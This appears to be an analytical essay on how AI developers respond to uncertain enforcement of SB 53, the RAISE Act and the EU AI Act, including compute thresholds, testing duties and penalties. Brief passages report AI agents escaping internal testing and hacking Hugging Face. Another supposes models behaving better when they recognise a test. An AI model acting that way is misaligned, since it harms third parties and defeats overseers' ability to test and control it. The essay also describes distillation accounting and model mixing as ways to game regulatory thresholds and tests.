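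California's attorney general does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53. His first major case against a developer over the safety of its testing relies on older laws. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack in which its agents hacked Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law on public nuisance on its first page. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that break other laws. The state may have relied on older laws partly because much of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident requires death or injury, and nobody was hurt in the attack.

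The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from practices he considers risky. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has cooperated. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, writes that the state accuses the company of stonewalling investigators.

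The state has now used the Unfair Competition Law against a leading AI developer, and any case over a training-data summary under AB 2013 would probably rest on the same law. For AB 2013, that may matter more than the case's outcome. Developers therefore have reason to think enforcement somewhat more likely than they did in January. They also have reason not to revise that estimate too far, because an attack on another company attracts much more attention than a vague summary on a web page, and the attorney general has a limited number of lawyers.

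### New York, Illinois and the threat from Washington

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, requires much the same as SB 53, including published safety frameworks and incident reports. A developer that already complies in California has therefore done most of the preparation, whatever it believes about enforcement in New York. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and will require independent audits from 2028. Developers can't meet that requirement by reusing a Californian document, so it would be a better test of whether they prepare for a law whose enforcement they doubt. There is little public evidence that they are preparing for the audits, as the option value of waiting predicts for a separate expense more than a year away.

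Johnston writes that OpenAI's affiliates are behind a $140 million political fund that opposes state lawmakers who pass AI rules. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's assembly. Donors would be unlikely to spend that much fighting rules they expected states not to enforce. But the money also serves to discourage stricter laws later, so we can't infer from it whether donors expect New York to enforce the RAISE Act in particular.

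The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI laws. The order can't repeal state laws by itself, but the government can challenge them in court or put financial pressure on states. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to stop state regulation.

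These attempts affect beliefs about every state at once. Suppose a developer thinks each of three state laws has a 20% chance of failing, and could prepare a single framework for all of them. If the laws fail for separate reasons, the chance that all three fail and the work is wasted is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the only danger is an act of Congress that would cancel all three, the chance is 20%. A developer that prepares only when it is more than 83% sure that the work will be needed, as in the earlier example with weak policing, would prepare in the first case and wait in the second, even though it gives each law the same chance of survival in both.

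xAI's appeal could have the same effect as an act of Congress. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports lawyers' fears that a broad ruling on free speech would endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 together. Even the lawyers opposing xAI think it will probably lose.

Such pressure can suspend a rule quickly, as it did in Colorado. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, which was due to apply from 30 June. Two weeks later, xAI, the US Justice Department and Colorado's own attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend its deadlines. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that companies then became immune from penalties for anything they did up to two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction.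 The state agreed to this before any judge had decided whether the law was valid.

Trump's order came about three weeks before California's AB 2013 and SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI and Anthropic complied with both laws, at least in form. Publishing a short document costs little, so even a developer that thought enforcement unlikely could find it worthwhile. Colorado's law, by contrast, would have required companies to change how they manage systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, which costs more and is harder to reverse.

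### The federal duty that disappeared

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, how they protected it from theft and what their safety tests had found. This requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

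A company that doubted in 2024 that this duty would last would have been right. It could already see that the next president could cancel the order without Congress, and that an election was due within about a year of the first reports. Outsiders can't tell how reporting changed after the revocation, because companies had filed the reports in confidence. Reporting probably stopped, since no general duty remained. Little may have been lost, because few if any released models had crossed the threshold by then.

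Some of what developers did to prepare for the federal duty lasted after it was revoked. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to let a federal AI institute test their models under voluntary agreements signed in 2024. SB 53 later adopted the same threshold as the revoked duty, 10^26 FLOP, so a developer that had learned to count its training computation and document its safety tests for the federal government could use that work in California. Under the biofuel mandate, by contrast, an investor who built a refinery too early could not put it to another use.

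### How well developers kept their pledges

Developers have also made promises that no law required, as American chemical companies did in the voluntary programmes of the 1990s. Sixteen companies eventually signed eight commitments that the White House negotiated in 2023, including some on outside testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored the companies with a rubric based on these commitments. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 53%.

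The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy the model. The average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The researchers could only score what companies had disclosed, and companies have some reason to keep their security measures secret. A zero may mean either poor security or undisclosed measures. The scores also don't show whether companies acted because of the pledge, since many would have tested their models anyway.

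At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) grades twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so most could have improved a good deal by copying their competitors. The grades measure the quality of the documents against a demanding standard, not whether companies kept their promises. Most of the companies did publish something by about the agreed date, which outsiders could easily check.

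Anthropic had pledged to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped this pledge, and under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is an example of time inconsistency that doesn't involve a government. Promising to pause is attractive while the danger is distant, but the promise is hardest to keep when it matters, because a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals and may make nobody safer. Anthropic changed its policy openly. SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its current promises but lets it replace them if it publishes its reasons.

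On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump, as did Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It commits their companies to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it directly. Even a company that planned no changes had good reason to sign, because Bonta and other attorneys general had urged Congress that month to regulate large models, and a voluntary pledge might make a binding law seem less urgent.

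Signing carried some risk, because a company that advertises its safety promises can be sued if they turn out to be false. California makes this argument in its case against OpenAI, alleging that the company deceived the public about its safety and security. If the state wins, public pledges would carry an expected penalty even where no AI law covers them. Companies might then keep more of their promises, or make promises like the accord's, which are too general for anyone to prove broken.

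## How would developers respond to compute, release and testing requirements?

So far, laws have mostly required AI developers to publish documents. A government could also set rules for models above a certain size, attach conditions to a release, or require models to pass a test. Obeying such rules can cost far more than writing a summary of training data, and there is little evidence yet of how developers respond to them. The table's predictions are therefore inferences from the theory and from other industries. "Strong", "middling" and "weak" stand for enforcement beliefs of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1.

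| Requirement | Strong belief | Middling belief | Weak belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra duties above a compute threshold | Developers near the threshold train smaller models, and those far above it comply | Developers near it shift work to stages that don't count | Developers train as planned and count carelessly |
| Conditions on release | Developers launch early if that exempts the model, and otherwise comply or skip the region | Developers launch nearly finished models early and rely on limited previews | Developers keep to their own schedule |
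| Testing before release | Developers run tests that could stop a launch | Developers run tests that satisfy the wording | Developers reuse the tests they already run |

### Eleven days of revenue

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days of revenue (0.03 × 365). A developer's expected fine is at most that amount multiplied by the chance of being fined.

Delaying a model puts only part of a developer's revenue at risk, because customers keep paying for older models. Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of €20 billion and expects a new model to bring in 15% of it, or about €8.2 million a day. The largest fine it could face is €600 million.

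| Chance of the full fine | Expected fine | In days of total revenue | Delay of the new model that costs as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | €540 million | 9.9 | 66 days |
| 0.4 | €240 million | 4.4 | 29 days |
| 0.1 | €60 million | 1.1 | 7 days |

If another month of safety tests would avoid the fine, a developer with the strong belief would run them, one with the middling belief would be almost indifferent, and one with the weak belief would release the model at once. The example overstates the cost of delay because a developer that isn't selling a model also saves the cost of running it, while a fine reduces profit by its full amount. But it understates the cost if customers leave for a rival during that month and never return.

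The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so small developers face a heavier maximum penalty relative to their size. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could lose up to 110 days of revenue.

Losing access to the European market could cost more than the fine. If the large developer earns 20% of its revenue in the EU, withdrawing only the new model there for a year would cost it 15% of that revenue, or €600 million, the same as the largest fine. Withdrawing all its models for the year would cost €4 billion, and a 2% chance of that would be a larger expected loss than a 10% chance of the fine.

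But the larger threat is harder to believe, because European businesses that rely on the models would suffer too. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that sceptics of the EU's ambitions in the European Parliament point out that most leading developers are based outside the EU. The Commission could more plausibly exclude a single developer, because its customers could switch to rivals that stayed.

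### How to count training computation

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets one ten times as high. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula that works for many language models:

training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. Another 2 trillion tokens would take it over. A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware. Training on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each at half its top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, would pass the EU's threshold after about 23 days and California's after about 234.

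Modern training has many stages, so the developer also has to know which ones to count. The EU's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, but the guidelines list exceptions.

| Counted | Not counted |
| --- | --- |
| Training the model, including later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that the public can access |
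| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model from which this one learns |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
| | Failed experiments that only teach the developer's staff something |

California's threshold counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). That list does not mention synthetic data, so a developer might argue that California, unlike the EU, does not count the compute used to generate it.

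### Staying below the line

The exception for larger models is the most useful one to a developer that wants to stay below the EU's threshold. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 500 billion parameters, using 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and never sells it. The large model generates 2 trillion tokens of private training text, which takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, since producing a token takes roughly a third as much computation as training on one. Training the small model on this text and other data takes another 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP for the small model and stays below the threshold, although the whole process used more than six times as much.

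This may not protect the developer for long. The Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, regardless of how much computation was used to train it, and says the list of exceptions may change. It also interprets "model" broadly, so a developer's later work on a large training run counts as part of the same model. A developer could therefore spend a lot on avoidance and still face the extra duties.

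Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

A developer's response probably depends on how far its planned training compute is from the threshold, though this is an inference. A company that had planned to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP might settle for 9 × 10^24 to avoid the EU's extra duties on risk assessment, incident reports and security. For a developer planning to use a hundred times as much, cutting compute to below the threshold would ruin the product. Developers who doubt enforcement are likely to give up real cuts in training before they give up creative accounting, which takes little effort and is easy to reverse.

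Training a model before a rule's start date would gain a developer little under the current EU law. The extension until August 2027 depends on when the developer put the model on the market, so a model trained but not released by August 2025 doesn't qualify. A future rule that instead exempted models by training date could cause a rush to start large training runs, even among developers that doubted it would be enforced.

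If developers are avoiding the threshold, there should be unusually many models just below 10^25 FLOP and unusually few just above it. This pattern will be hard to see from outside. Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, plot estimates by the research group Epoch AI against California's threshold, but outside estimates are often too rough to show which side of a line a model falls on. Developers above the EU's threshold must report their figure to the Commission to two significant digits, but those below it don't have to report at all, so the Commission would need to ask developers that claim to be just below the line for their calculations.

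A fall in training computation is poor evidence of avoidance by itself. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it was getting better returns from extra training in reasoning, which it could apply to a smaller model, than from a larger initial run. Epoch AI expected growth in training computation to resume once OpenAI had scaled up the new method. A fall would suggest avoidance only if it brought a model to just below a legal threshold, and the evidence would be stronger if this happened only among developers that the law covers.

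### Chips bought before export controls

The closest example of companies rushing to buy before an expected rule on computing comes from the chip trade. In October 2022 the US stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, so Nvidia designed a slower version, the A800, to sell there. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $1 billion of A800s for delivery that year, and $4 billion of chips for 2024, amid fears of further controls. The US restricted the A800 that October, before the second set of orders was due. A year later, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. The US restricted this memory in December 2024.

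Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and demand for AI chips was rising quickly everywhere, so it is unclear how much of the buying was due to the expected controls. After the 2022 ban, the buyers also had little reason to doubt enforcement.

Stockpiling makes sense because a company can go on using chips that it already owns. Suppose a developer buys $1 billion worth of chips six months early. It pays $40 million in interest at 8% a year and loses perhaps $150 million because better chips come out in the meantime. If going without the chips would cost it $1 billion, buying early is worthwhile when it believes the probability of enforcement is above 0.19. This suggests that a rule requiring licenses for new chip purchases would cause stockpiling at the middling belief as well as the strong one. A training threshold should not, since it applies to a model no matter when the developer bought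 the chips. If purchases rose just as fast before the deadline in countries outside the rule's reach, the rule probably wasn't the cause.

### Did developers rush to launch before August 2025?

Developers had until August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025, which gave them a reason to release early. If they valued the extra two years, we would expect them to have released nearly finished models before the cutoff.

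The launch dates show no clear rush to beat the 2 August deadline. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and Google began offering its Deep Think version of Gemini 2.5 to some subscribers on 1 August. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Launching about a week earlier would have put either release before the deadline. Several developers release models every few months, so one launch on the day before the deadline could easily be chance.

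One explanation is that the extension was worth little, since the European Commission could not fine anyone for the first year. Another is that some developers already had it. The Commission says that the extension covers a model for its whole life, including later work on the same large training run. If Opus 4.1 came from the same run as Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May, the extension could have covered it too. Outsiders usually can't tell which models share a run, so the release dates don't show whether developers doubted the rule.

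High-risk systems will provide a better test, because the EU's exemption for them has no fixed end. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems on sale before the new deadlines fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have separate terms. Suppose launching hiring software a few weeks early costs a company €2 million in faults and repairs, and the exemption saves it €10 million if the EU enforces the rule. Launching early is then worthwhile if the company puts the chance of enforcement above 20%, so companies that think enforcement is likely, or even moderately likely, should launch early.

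When companies only half believe a rule will be enforced, they can rush to launch products before it applies without preparing to comply. This suggests that EU launches of hiring software will cluster in the autumn of 2027, before the December deadline, and that companies will then avoid redesigning those products. The prediction is wrong if these launches follow the same pattern as launches of similar software outside the EU.

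### Withholding, previews and internal use

A developer that expects strict enforcement can also keep a model out of the region. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The dispute was mainly about data protection rather than the AI Act. Meta also gave its models away, so it lost less immediate revenue by withholding one than a company that charges for access would.

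A developer that expects no enforcement has little reason to withhold a model from Europe. Longer gaps between American and European launches would therefore suggest that developers strongly expect enforcement, especially if the gaps appeared only for models that the rule covers. However, a developer may also withhold a model to put pressure on legislators. A delay of a few weeks could be a bargaining tactic, while a developer that never launches a model in Europe has probably decided that compliance would cost more than the model would earn there.

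A less expensive option for developers is to release a model only as a limited preview. The Decoder reports that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos Preview model only to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies. This isn't evidence of avoidance, because the model's hacking ability was reason enough to restrict it and the Commission could not yet fine anyone. But a future preview could avoid the EU's duties, which begin when a developer first supplies a model for commercial use on the European market, even free of charge. A preview for a few European customers would start those duties, while one confined to American customers might not.

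The developer could also keep the model internal for longer. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the European Commission maintains that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, but one of its officials said in October 2026 that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. But the Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example if the model is essential to a service that the company sells.

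By inference, developers that expect strict release rules but little enforcement before release will use their best models internally for longer before releasing them. That would be unfortunate, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during internal testing. If the prediction is right, the time between the end of training and release should grow, mainly for models above the threshold. It could also grow because developers are doing more safety work, so a researcher would need to know how they were using the models during that time.

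### Why a vague test is easy to pass

The EU AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and to try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It doesn't list the tests or specify which results should stop a release. In California, developers must assess, among other risks, the risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people or causes at least $1 billion in damage, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers can't test for that directly, so they have to choose a proxy, such as questions about dangerous viruses, and they can choose an easy one.

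Suppose the developer with €20 billion in turnover can run a thorough test for €10 million, with a 30% chance of finding a fault that delays the launch by two months and costs €500 million. A superficial test costs €1 million and has a 3% chance of finding the fault. The expected cost is €160 million for the thorough test and €16 million for the superficial one, a difference of €144 million.

If the regulator would recognise a superficial test only half the time, the expected fine for using one is half the enforcement belief times €600 million. That is €270 million at the strong belief, €120 million at the middling one and €30 million at the weak one. Only the developer with the strong belief runs the thorough test. If the regulator could always recognise a superficial test, the expected fine at the middling belief would double to €240 million, and that developer would run the thorough test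 too. The regulator's ability to judge tests can therefore matter as much as its willingness to punish.

The example leaves out the developer's own interest in finding faults before customers do. That interest should lead to more testing than the fines alone would, but it is weakest for harms to people who are neither customers nor likely to sue.

### What a test can enforce

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, work out mathematically which requirements a regulator can enforce by testing a model without seeing how it works. In their scheme, each developer pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on test results. Developers know more than the regulator about their own models. A good scheme uses this knowledge by making entry unprofitable for those whose models break the requirement and profitable for the rest.

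In one of the paper's experiments, the fee is 15 and the most valuable licence is worth 250. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing the test and earning that licence, its developer expects 12.5, which is less than the fee, and stays out. If a weaker test gives the model a 20% chance, the developer expects 50 and enters. To keep bad models out, the chance must be no higher than 15 ÷ 250, or 6%. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, because it loses the fee if it can't show its model is good.

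Even accurate tests can't enforce every requirement in this way. Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme can keep out all the bad models and admit all the good ones only if mixing forbidden models never produces an allowed result. (Mathematically, the set of forbidden results must be closed and convex.)

A checklist can fail this condition. Suppose a model must refuse at least 65% of dangerous requests about chemistry and at least 65% of those about hacking. Model A refuses 90% of the chemistry requests and 50% of the hacking requests, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. If the developer sends each request to A or B at random, the service refuses 70% in both subjects and passes, although neither model has improved. The regulator could deny a license to anything with those results, but it would then also reject a single model that refuses 70% in both subjects.

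The regulator could instead require an average of 75% across the two subjects. The mixture would fail, as A and B do, but a model that refused every chemistry request and only half the hacking requests would pass. The regulator has to choose between a rule that developers can game and one that allows a serious weakness. Testing for only one danger avoids this problem but leaves out the others.

These results show what is possible under ideal conditions. Singh and colleagues tested the scheme on bird photographs and simulated data, not on advanced language models, and they assume that developers act on expected profit. The test results also have to represent what customers will get, which they would not if a model behaved better when it recognised a test. The scheme doesn't physically stop anyone from releasing a model, so a developer that doubted enforcement could skip the fee and sell without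 a licence.

### Who can check the developers?

The Commission has said that when it enforces the rules, it will consider that outside evaluators are still developing and may use inconsistent methods. This is fair to developers that can't find a qualified evaluator, but it also gives developers that can find one an excuse for a weak test. They can expect to have that excuse for as long as qualified evaluators are scarce.

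The Decoder reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber before the Commission had decided which of its bodies would use it. At the time, the Commission still needed developers' consent to examine their models. Its spokesman would not say whether it had asked Anthropic for access to Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only public body that had tested Mythos directly. A regulator that needs a developer's cooperation has a reason not to antagonise it. Access also creates a security risk, since someone could steal the model from the regulator.

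The Commission can now evaluate a model without that consent, even before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It may not have enough skilled staff to do so. The open letter that Uuk describes also criticises the most demanding duties for still relying on developers' own declarations, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check their claims about computation and test results. If the AI Office could examine two models a year and developers released twenty, each model would have a one-in-ten chance of a proper check. Developers that expected their rivals to cut corners could then pass the tipping point at which cutting corners becomes safe for everyone.

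Company employees could supply some of the missing information. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. An employee who knows that a test was designed to be easy may be more useful to the regulator than another evaluator. The regulator still has to hear about problems in time, and news of the Hugging Face attack came from the companies, though accounts differ on how. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) relays a complaint by Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, that the EU learned of the attack from a company's blog post. The Indian Express reported that the companies had told the Commission first.

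The AI Office's first evaluation of a model would be a good check on the predictions about testing. By inference, developers who think enforcement is moderately likely should then make their own tests harder, especially in the subjects that the office examined. If their tests stay the same, either they still doubt that a bad result will lead to a penalty, or they were already testing thoroughly. If a developer had delayed a launch because of its own test, that would suggest it was already testing thoroughly. In the first months of enforcement, the leading developers published training summaries that left out important details, which suggests that developers will also improve how their tests look on paper before they improve the tests themselves.

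### What transfers badly from older industries

Some of the older evidence is hard to apply to AI because there are few leading developers. Shimshack and Ward compared 217 paper mills, but a study of six developers could hardly separate the effect of a fine from one company's change of strategy. A regulator can watch six companies more easily than 217 mills. But each of the six matters more to the economy, so the government may find it harder to shut one down.

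AI developers also often release a new model within months of the last, whereas carmakers in the 1970s needed years for a significant design change. A developer can wait to see how a regulator treats one model and adjust the next, so it loses less by waiting than a carmaker did. By the time a fine arrives, customers may have moved on to a newer model. For the same reason, an exemption for old models is worth less than one for old trucks, unless it also covers new versions.

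AI companies also get far more publicity than paper mills or hospitals. This should make developers who doubt a rule will be enforced behave better than the expected penalty alone would make them, at least on matters that journalists can understand. Publicity also makes the effect of a rule harder to measure. The Hugging Face attack happened within weeks of the EU's enforcement date, and the Digital SME Alliance, a trade group, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence", according to Tech Policy Press. If developers tightened their tests that autumn, they may have been reacting to the attack rather than to the Commission's new powers.

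Finally, some developers ask for regulation. Shen and Lim describe AI companies as divided over SB 53, with Anthropic supporting it early but preferring a consistent federal approach. DuPont similarly lobbied for limits on the refrigerants it was ready to replace. But DuPont had a particular product to sell, while a developer that supports a safety law may be worried about the technology, want one national law instead of many state ones, or hope to burden smaller rivals. Its support is therefore weak evidence of whether it expects enforcement. Support for a provision that would constrain the developer itself, such as letting outside evaluators delay its launches, would be better evidence that it wants the rule to work.
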